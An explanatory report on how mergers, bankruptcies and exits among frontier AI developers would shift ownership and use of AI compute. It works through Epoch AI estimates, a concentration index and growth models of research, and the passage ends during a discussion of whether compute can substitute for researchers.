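# How mergers and exits among AI developers would change who has computing power and how fast AI advances

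## What developers use compute for, and how it changes hands

An AI developer, often called a lab, is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose AI models. The few that build the most capable models are called frontier developers, and each needs very large numbers of specialised chips to do so. Consolidation means either that fewer independent developers remain or that the largest ones use a growing share of the chips. It happens when developers merge, go bankrupt or stop competing. What then happens to the chips and to the pace of AI progress depends a good deal on what the developers used the chips for and who owned them.

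Compute is the industry's word for computing capacity, meaning the AI chips running in data centres, weighted by how powerful each one is. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak calculating speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. A developer with a million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry's inputs and outputs.

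OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies with enormous numbers of chips, but they share those chips with the systems that choose which posts and adverts people see and, in Google's case, with cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a developer that rents its chips goes out of business, the cloud company keeps them and can rent them to anyone who pays, including customers that aren't frontier developers.

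### Experiments, final training runs and inference

Developers use compute for experiments, final training runs, and inference. Experiments consist of training runs at various scales to test ideas, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released. The final training run produces the model that the developer releases. Inference is running a finished model to answer users or do work for them. The compute used for experiments and final training runs is called R&D compute.

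The final training run, which is what people usually mean by the cost of training a model, is a small part of what developers spend on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took the R&D compute bills of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock-market filings and compared them with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. They estimated the cost of the final runs by dividing the number of calculations in each run by the speed the chips actually reach, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final runs came to 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars are wide. Chips also stand idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of calculations than of spending.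 Still, most of the spending went on exploration at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and the two Chinese firms spent under $220 million each.

A developer's final training run can shrink while its spending on R&D compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, in a year when OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

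Inference competes with research for the same chips. At OpenAI, research had the larger share of compute in 2024, and the two had roughly equal shares in 2025. They also overlap, because researchers now delegate part of their work to AI agents, which run on inference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day at list prices in October 2026. When the company asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%.

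People disagree about how much using AI speeds up AI research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and that about 80% of the acceleration could come from the growing use of AI in research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

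These proportions affect how much a developer gains from a takeover. If a developer acquired a rival's chips and kept dividing its research compute the same way, it would use most of the extra research capacity for more experiments and only a little for a bigger final training run. The gain would depend on how many good ideas it had lacked the chips to test, and on whether the two companies had been running the same experiments separately. If it also took on the rival's customers, much of the acquired capacity would already be in use serving them.

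### Why more compute and better methods improve models

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, a program has the model predict the next fragment of a text and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error, over and over. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six arithmetic operations per weight per fragment, so that

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of text fragments).

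With more compute, a developer can train a larger model or train on more text, and the model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth but flattening curve. Each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying compute rather than adding a fixed amount, which is why people in the field count in doublings. Two equal developers that pool all their compute gain a single doubling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, which is a doubling about every six months without a merger.

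Post-training follows pretraining, and in it the model is trained on problems with checkable answers and on ratings of its replies. This stage can matter more than pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the pretraining error OpenAI has published for its successive models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

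Better methods of this and other kinds are called algorithmic progress: the same capability for less compute. Multiplying the two factors gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical training compute × gain from algorithmic progress since some reference date.

If a developer uses four times as much training compute as a year ago, and its methods now need only a third as much compute for a given result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. The gain from better methods is hard to measure, but it shows up partly in prices. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI finding that the cost of answering a question on a graduate-level science test, at a fixed standard, falls about 13-fold a year. That figure also reflects cheaper chips and sellers' margins, so it is not a clean estimate of algorithmic progress.

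When a company breaks up, contracts determine who gets its chips, while its methods leave with the people who know them. Several rivals often have those methods already.

### How researchers measure progress

One common approach combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into a single scale. A single benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models once they get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, avoids this problem with a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as C − D grows. When C equals D, the model is expected to get about half marks. Models that have taken several of the same benchmarks make it possible to put all the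 results on one scale.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) stresses that the method assumes nothing about how capability grows with time or compute. That makes the index suitable for detecting changes in the pace of AI progress, for instance after a merger.

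METR's time horizon is based instead on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of task, timed on human experts, that a model completes with 50% success. METR times skilled contractors on each task, has the AI agent attempt it six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, and it doesn't guarantee success on tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest inconsistently.

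The horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR (2026) estimated that it doubled about every 131 days for models since 2023. But the 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR warned that anything above 16 hours was unreliable on that set of tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. The models did worse on these. For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

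Neither measure is a good guide to ordinary work. Naam compared the horizons that the benchmarks imply, at 80% success, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The tasks that AI completed at that rate took people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, so the benchmark figures were more than thirty times too long. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two that top the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee. The measures are more useful for comparing the pace of progress from year to year, though a gap of a few points shouldn't be given much weight.

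### The frontier and those catching up

"AI progress" can mean that the best model improves, which is frontier progress, or that other models get closer to it. Twenty models have held the lead since early 2024, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, according to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*. Meanwhile, 180 models have overtaken the release version of GPT-4. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* estimates that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, typically trail the leaders by six to twelve months.

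Catching up should take less compute than leading, because a follower can skip experiments whose results are already known. It can learn those results from papers, rumours or new hires, or it can train on the leader's outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. If followers do save on experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their R&D compute than of the leader's. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% hardly does, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. A merger could easily help the leader and hurt the followers, or the reverse, so whether it speeds up progress depends on which developers' progress is meant.

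### How a developer leaves

A developer has four things that others may want: chips (or the contracts to rent them), staff, model weights and customers. These do not always change hands together.

- In a merger all four pass to the combined company, apart from the staff who quit. xAI became part of the rocket company SpaceX in this way.
- In an acquihire a larger firm hires the start-up's key people and licenses its technology without buying the company. The buyer gets the staff and the right to use the weights, while the chip contracts and the customers stay behind with a firm that may never train another large model.
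- When a large company closes its own frontier lab, it keeps the weights and sets the chips to other work, such as ranking adverts or serving cloud customers. The researchers transfer or join rivals, and the lab's users switch to another developer's model.
- Bankruptcy sends rented chips back to the cloud company. Creditors take or sell the chips that the developer owned, along with the weights, and staff and customers scatter among the survivors.
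- A developer that turns landlord keeps its chips and weights but rents the chips to a rival. Staff and customers stay for as long as it still has models worth working on and paying for. SpaceX has gone part of the way: it rents its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic while expanding a second site.
- A government could order developers to pool their resources. Chips and weights would then go into one programme, staff would join it or resign, and the terms of the order would decide whether customers kept their service.

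Model weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing, but a chip can do only one job at a time. Researchers decide for themselves where to work, so a buyer that counted on getting a whole team may get only half of it.

### Stock, division and use

It helps to ask three separate questions about any of these events: how much compute exists afterwards, taking into account chips that somebody would have ordered if the event hadn't happened; how developers and other users divide that compute; and how skilfully and eagerly those who hold it use it to build better models.

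When a developer exits, total computing power can end up lower than it would have been, while a surviving developer ends up with more. For example, developers A and B might each have a million H100e and another million on order for next year. If both continued, they would have two million each next year, or four million in total. If B instead fails, A takes over its existing chips, and B's order lapses with no other buyer, the total next year is three million, 25% less. A has all of it, 50% more than if B had survived. Whether the best model then improves faster depends on how A uses its chips. A no longer duplicates B's research, but it also has no rival about to overtake it, and may prefer to use the extra capacity to serve B's former customers. A third developer trying to catch up would find fewer chips to rent and have one fewer competitor to learn from.

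## Measurements of who owns and who uses AI compute

Nobody publishes a complete count of the world's AI chips, and most developers don't disclose how many they use. Epoch AI publishes the most detailed estimates, with one set for the companies that own the chips and another for the developers that use them. The distinction matters for mergers and exits because if OpenAI failed, for example, the largest user would disappear while the list of owners would hardly change.

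### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five American companies are called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google had about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or the capacity they rent abroad.

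To get these figures, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from the makers' reported revenue and typical prices. It then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest cloud and internet customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half splits between them. Epoch AI checks these estimates against the buyers' capital spending. The analysts' figures gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. Keeping that share for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a smaller share of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, even though Meta was rushing into AI, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales to about 13%.

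The 71% is a rough estimate. In a newsletter post on the same data, Epoch AI put the five companies' share at "about two-thirds". The figures also include chips that have been delivered but not yet installed. Epoch AI also treats a technology company as the owner of some data centres that it owns jointly with outside investors or has pledged as security for loans. In a bankruptcy, those investors and lenders would have a say in who gets the chips.

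### Who uses them

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for the five developers it considers the most important users. It judges that each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true number.

| Developer | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, times an assumed share |
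| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, times an assumed share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company filings and data-centre tracking |

The estimate for OpenAI is among the better supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. To convert this power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. It uses the power draw of typical servers, 1,275 watts per H100 and 1,833 watts per GB200, and adds about 14% for other computing equipment. The GB200 is a newer chip that counts as about 2.5 H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud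 bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024, however, the cloud bill implies about a third more compute than the power figure.

The estimate for Anthropic depends on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. Victor Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, describes the memo as a boast about OpenAI's lead, so OpenAI had a reason to put the figure low. Epoch AI multiplies a slightly lower figure, 1,377 megawatts, by about 865 H100e per megawatt, the average for Anthropic's mixture of Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, and gets 1.19 million H100e. Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power according to the memo, but reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025, perhaps because it added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less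 per chip. A total above a million is plausible because two Amazon campuses that appear to serve Anthropic held an estimated 500,000 to 700,000 H100e combined, and it has other suppliers.

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs the hard part is the split inside the parent company. Google had about 3.42 million H100e running, and its finance chief has said that around half of its AI compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models and research take 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

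3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million H100e.

Epoch AI acknowledges that both percentages involve a good deal of guesswork. For Meta, it assumes that the lab gets about 52% of the company's running chips and adds a small amount of rented capacity. Because of this guesswork, estimates of how much compute Google would free by closing DeepMind range from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because its parent's stock-market filings describe its two main data centres. Even so, Epoch AI gives two different medians, 635,000 H100e in its documentation and 615,000 in its summary. The documentation allows for a one-in-three chance that part of an extension was already running at the end of the year.

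The five estimates also differ in what they cover. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the developers may be unable to switch those chips to research. Epoch AI includes this compute in its estimate for Anthropic, which pays for it, but probably leaves it out of its estimate for OpenAI. Including it could raise the OpenAI estimate by up to a quarter.

### What has changed in 2026

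The ranking at the end of 2025 may already be out of date, though Epoch AI has not yet published comparable estimates for 2026. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for the whole of 2025. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. SpaceX had expanded to about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that 1.1 million of these remained for SpaceX's own lab after it leased a data centre to Anthropic.

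World compute has grown more slowly. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, says the comparison is between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. It explains that the capacity to run agents depends not only on raw speed but also on a chip's memory, its connections to other chips and its support for low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, provided about 73% of the capacity for running agents by mid-2026 but only 50% of the peak speed. By Epoch AI's model, one GB300, among Nvidia's newest chips, can serve eight times as many agent requests as an H200 from the generation before,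 a much bigger advantage than it has in peak speed. In a test with a real AI model, though, the GB300 achieved only about half of what Epoch's model predicted.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) unit measures only a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, so an H100e figure would probably overstate the capacity for serving customers that a developer gained by taking over a failed rival's older chips.

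### Why the five probably used under half

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but not all of it was running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million was in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the larger estimate and 51% of the smaller one.

The second percentage is probably too high, however. If installation took two quarters, Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running, and the estimates for their labs would have to be lower. Adjusting for this gives about 47%. The share is therefore likely under half, but given the error bars, it could be higher.

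Epoch AI hasn't attempted a full breakdown of the rest. Some of it is Google and Meta computing power that their AI labs don't use. Smaller developers train and run their own language models, and many companies run open-weight models. Image and audio generation, biology and robotics also use AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon build their own models too, but outsiders don't know the size of those efforts.

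A developer can get more chips without a rival failing, by outbidding users who aren't building frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been doing this. Epoch AI thinks they are the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices in 2026. Some of those other users would be hard to outbid. Meta, for example, earns over $200 billion a year from adverts that its recommendation systems help to place.

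### How quickly a share can grow

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of running compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a simple illustration of where faster growth would lead. Suppose that the two have 20% of the total and multiply their compute by four each year, while the world's compute triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*.

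The pair's share doubles in about 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5, and doubles again to 80% after about 4.8. The share cannot exceed 100%, which the formula would predict soon after five and a half years. Before then, the pair's growth must slow to that of the world total, or the world total must grow faster. Forecasts that extend the developers' past growth have to allow for this.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. Li's figure of 2.6-fold growth over the past year is below the threefold growth that Epoch AI assumed. Josh You similarly finds, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year and the two developers still quadruple theirs, their share doubles in about 1.6 years and reaches 80% in a little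 over three years. If the developers' growth slows to threefold, their share takes almost five years to double.

This calculation includes no mergers or bankruptcies. Two developers could end up with most of the world's AI compute just by growing faster than everyone else for a few years, so a study of a merger would have to separate its effect from that trend.

### A concentration index

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms much more weight than small ones.

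Treating the five developers as if they were the whole market, the medians give

28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220.

The same calculation on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 gives about 2,190. The five developers' combined compute roughly quadrupled between the two dates, but the split among them became barely more unequal.

Now suppose that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, left the race and all its compute passed to Anthropic. Anthropic's share would rise to 29.46%, slightly above OpenAI's, and the index would become

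28.45² + 25.84² + 29.46² + 16.26² ≈ 2,610.

The 390-point increase is twice the product of the two shares being combined (2 × 19.42 × 10.04). Moving only the about 280,000 H100e in the data centre that SpaceX leases to Anthropic would add about 130 points.

Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, though the companies can try to rebut this. The hypothetical takeover far exceeds both thresholds, but this is an illustration, not a legal finding. A court would start with the products that customers could switch between, whereas compute is something developers buy to make their products. Counting only five developers also guarantees that the index exceeds 1,800, because it cannot fall below 2,000 in a market of five firms.

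If the market is instead all running AI compute, whether the takeover crosses the threshold depends on the total. If the total was 16 million H100e, the five developers together contribute only about 325 points to the index and the takeover adds 57, well short of the threshold. If it was 12 million, the takeover adds 102, just over the threshold. The level of the index would also depend on how the other users' share, half or more of the total, is divided among them, which nobody has measured.

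The index also doesn't measure how much compute the remaining developers have in total. If SpaceXAI's chips went to ranking adverts instead of to Anthropic, the index for the remaining four developers would be about 2,620, almost the same as after the takeover, but the four would have 10% less compute between them than the five had before.

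## Growth models: what pooling compute would do to research

A developer that takes over a rival's chips gets more compute all at once. Its models might improve faster from then on, or they might jump ahead once and return to the old pace of improvement. Economists who study how research raises productivity have equations that distinguish these two outcomes, and several researchers have adapted the equations to AI.

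### Compute, methods and capability

The model that is easiest to apply to a merger comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by METR's time horizon at 50% success, *Y*. Their first equation is

*Y* = F(*A* × *C*),

where *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the developer's methods. Their product is effective compute. F can be any smooth function, but the equation does assume that doubling *A* and doubling *C* have the same effect.

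The second equation describes how methods improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where *E* is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much more a developer discovers in a given month if it has more compute for experiments that month. If λ is 1, doubling the experiments doubles the rate of discovery, and if λ is 0.6, doubling them raises it by only about 50%. The exponent β (beta) is positive if ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* makes this easier to see:

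growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β.

If *E* stopped growing, *A* would keep rising for a while, but the growing denominator would slow it down more and more. If *E* grows steadily, the growth of *A* settles at the rate that keeps the fraction constant. That happens when β times the growth of *A* equals λ times the growth of *E*, so

long-run growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*.

If a developer keeps the same split of R&D compute between experiments and final training runs, *C* and *E* grow together. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to compute's, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the horizon's.

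The second equation goes back to *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995). Many growth models of the time implied that an economy doing more research would grow faster for as long as it kept up that level of research. Jones argued that this didn't fit the record of industrialised countries. In his model, long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth, not on the size of the research effort.

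The value of β affects whether a merger would speed up research permanently or only for a while. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that one of the older models is the special case in which β = 0 and λ = 1. Under that model, a developer with 3.5 times the compute would improve its methods 3.5 times as fast indefinitely. If β is above zero, the speed-up fades. Evidence from other industries favours a positive β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on fields from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more research effort.

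### How well the model fits

The model implies that if a developer trains several models with the same methods, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

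They fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for these starting levels. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large models on the same text instead of giving the large ones more. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

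This is reasonably good support for the first equation, but it doesn't test the second, because the methods within each family barely change. The model also yields an estimate of 3.5-fold algorithmic progress a year, which agrees with earlier work, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans as reported in 2025, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If larger training runs also bring diminishing returns, as the flattening suggests they may, a system that completes week-long tasks half the time would arrive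 seven years late instead of two.

The dates are outdated because they extend a trend in which horizons doubled every seven months, and recent models have improved faster than that. The link between compute growth and capability growth is the part that matters for mergers.

### A merger worked through

Consider the most extreme merger, in which all five of the developers that Epoch AI tracks pool their compute. At the end of 2025 they had about 3.5 times as much between them as OpenAI, the largest. If the combined developer used its compute in the same proportions as OpenAI, *C* and *E* would both rise 3.5-fold. At the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, it would have reached the same level by itself in

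ln 3.5 / ln 4 ≈ 0.90 years,

or about eleven months.

The result for capability is the same in the model. Suppose λ/β is 1, which is close to most estimates. The additional experiments eventually make the developer's methods 3.5 times as efficient, so effective compute rises 3.5² ≈ 12-fold. In an ordinary year it would have risen 4² = 16-fold, so the gain is again ln 12.25 / ln 16 ≈ 0.90 of a year's growth. After that, compute goes back to growing fourfold a year and capability grows at its old rate, so the combined developer's lead over where OpenAI would have been stays at eleven months.

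These numbers, like the others in this section that apply the model to mergers, are illustrations and not forecasts. They assume that the developer can use every chip as well as its previous owner did, that no staff leave, and that customers use the same share of compute as before.

The developer benefits from a larger training run as soon as the run is finished, but additional experiments take time to improve its methods. If λ is 0.6, nearly 60% of that improvement (counted in doublings) arrives in the first ten months. If λ is 0.2, just over half takes two and a half years to arrive.

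More realistic mergers would advance the frontier much less. If Anthropic took over SpaceXAI's compute, its total would rise by about half, equivalent to three and a half months of growth. But the combined developer would have had only about 4% more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. If compute alone determined who had the best model, the merger would move the frontier forward by about nine days.

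In this model, a merger's lasting effect on investment in compute eventually outweighs the chips that changed hands. Suppose the merger of all five left the combined developer with less reason to hurry, and its compute grew threefold a year instead of fourfold. Its advantage would be gone when 3.5 × 3^*t* = 4^*t*, after about four years and four months, and from then on it would have less compute than OpenAI would have had without the merger.

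### If the developers already learn from each other

The eleven-month figure treats OpenAI as if it learned nothing from its rivals. At the other extreme, every finding spreads to all five developers immediately. OpenAI's methods then already reflect the experiments run on all five developers' chips, and pooling does nothing to improve them. Only training compute jumps. With λ/β = 1, effective compute rises 3.5-fold instead of 12-fold, and the gain is

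ln 3.5 / ln 16 ≈ 0.45 years,

half as much as before.

This gain shrinks as λ/β rises, because methods then account for more of normal progress and training compute for less. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the ratio at about 0.95 when they measured research effort by the growth of OpenAI's compute and staff, and got higher values when they used the number of published papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At 1.9, the gain shrinks to less than four months.

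Spillovers make the ratio hard to estimate because OpenAI's researchers draw on academic work that isn't counted in OpenAI's compute or staff numbers. Ho and Whitfill think academic research effort has probably grown more slowly than the companies' effort. If it were included, the same progress would have come from slower-growing inputs, so the true ratio could be higher than 0.95.

Statistical studies of AI models would have to measure how much developers learn from each other. Until that is settled, the growth model gives a range of roughly five to eleven months for the merger of all five developers, which leaves out duplication.

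### Duplicated research

The full-spillover case assumes that five developers working separately discover exactly as much as one developer with all their compute. They could discover more or less than that, depending on λ and on how often they make the same discoveries.

Suppose there are five equal developers, each making progress at a rate of 1, and λ is 0.6. A single developer with all their compute would progress at a rate of 5^0.6 ≈ 2.63. If the five share everything and never find the same thing, their combined rate is 5, about 1.9 times the pooled rate. If they always find the same things, their combined rate is 1, about 0.38 times the pooled rate. The five match the pooled developer when a little over half of their findings (2.63/5) are distinct. The table repeats the calculation for other values of λ.

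| λ | Separate rate ÷ pooled rate, no overlap | Separate rate ÷ pooled rate, complete overlap | Share of findings that must be distinct to match pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.72 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.38 | 53% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 100% |

Slower research doesn't necessarily set back the best model, because the pooled developer can also do a training run five times as large. With λ = 0.6, λ/β = 1 and compute quadrupling each year, the two effects together put the frontier about 1.2 years ahead in the long run if the developers had been completely duplicating each other's work, and about 0.2 years ahead if their work had never overlapped. The second figure falls to zero at λ = 0.5. Below that, merging developers that don't overlap sets the frontier back, eventually by about 1.7 years at λ = 0.2.

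Unfortunately, nobody knows. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, attribute a λ below 1 to researchers "stepping on toes". Two of them may hit on the same improvement to inkjet printing without knowing of each other, or companies may deliberately race to be first with a more powerful chip. Jones and Williams argue that λ is at least about 0.5 for the US economy. They take low-end figures for the return on R&D (30%) and for its share of output (2.2%), multiply them, and divide by productivity growth of 1.25%:

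0.30 × 0.022 / 0.0125 ≈ 0.53.

In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined many published estimates of λ and found an average of only about 0.2, along with some evidence of publication bias. Erdil and colleagues add that the data often can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean measured research effort had no effect on progress. They say this is partly because it is hard to identify which research contributed to a given improvement. The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate because it requires only two growth rates.

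Even a good estimate from a whole industry would be hard to apply to a merged developer, because it would already include duplication between companies. A merged developer could avoid some of that duplication by deciding who works on what. Other losses would remain because some experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished, however many chips are available. The advantage of separate developers in the table is also less certain than it looks, because a merged developer could split itself into five teams that choose their own projects and share their results. Separation only helps if teams under one management end up with more similar ideas than teams at rival companies do. This is plausible, but the equation assumes it without explaining why it would happen.

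### Whether chips can replace researchers

The models so far treat compute as the only input to research, but the buyer in a takeover might get all the chips and lose half the staff. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well compute and researchers can replace each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a developer raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce eventually limits progress.

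Whitfill and Wu assumed that developers choose the cheapest mix of the two, which gives an equation that they could fit to data:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant.

They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the developers bought so much more of it that its share of their research costs rose. This gave a σ of 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like good substitutes.

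They then tried a second version, which assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. They divided a developer's research compute by the compute in its training runs to get the number of such experiments it could run. Training runs had grown so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. This version estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers almost perfect complements.

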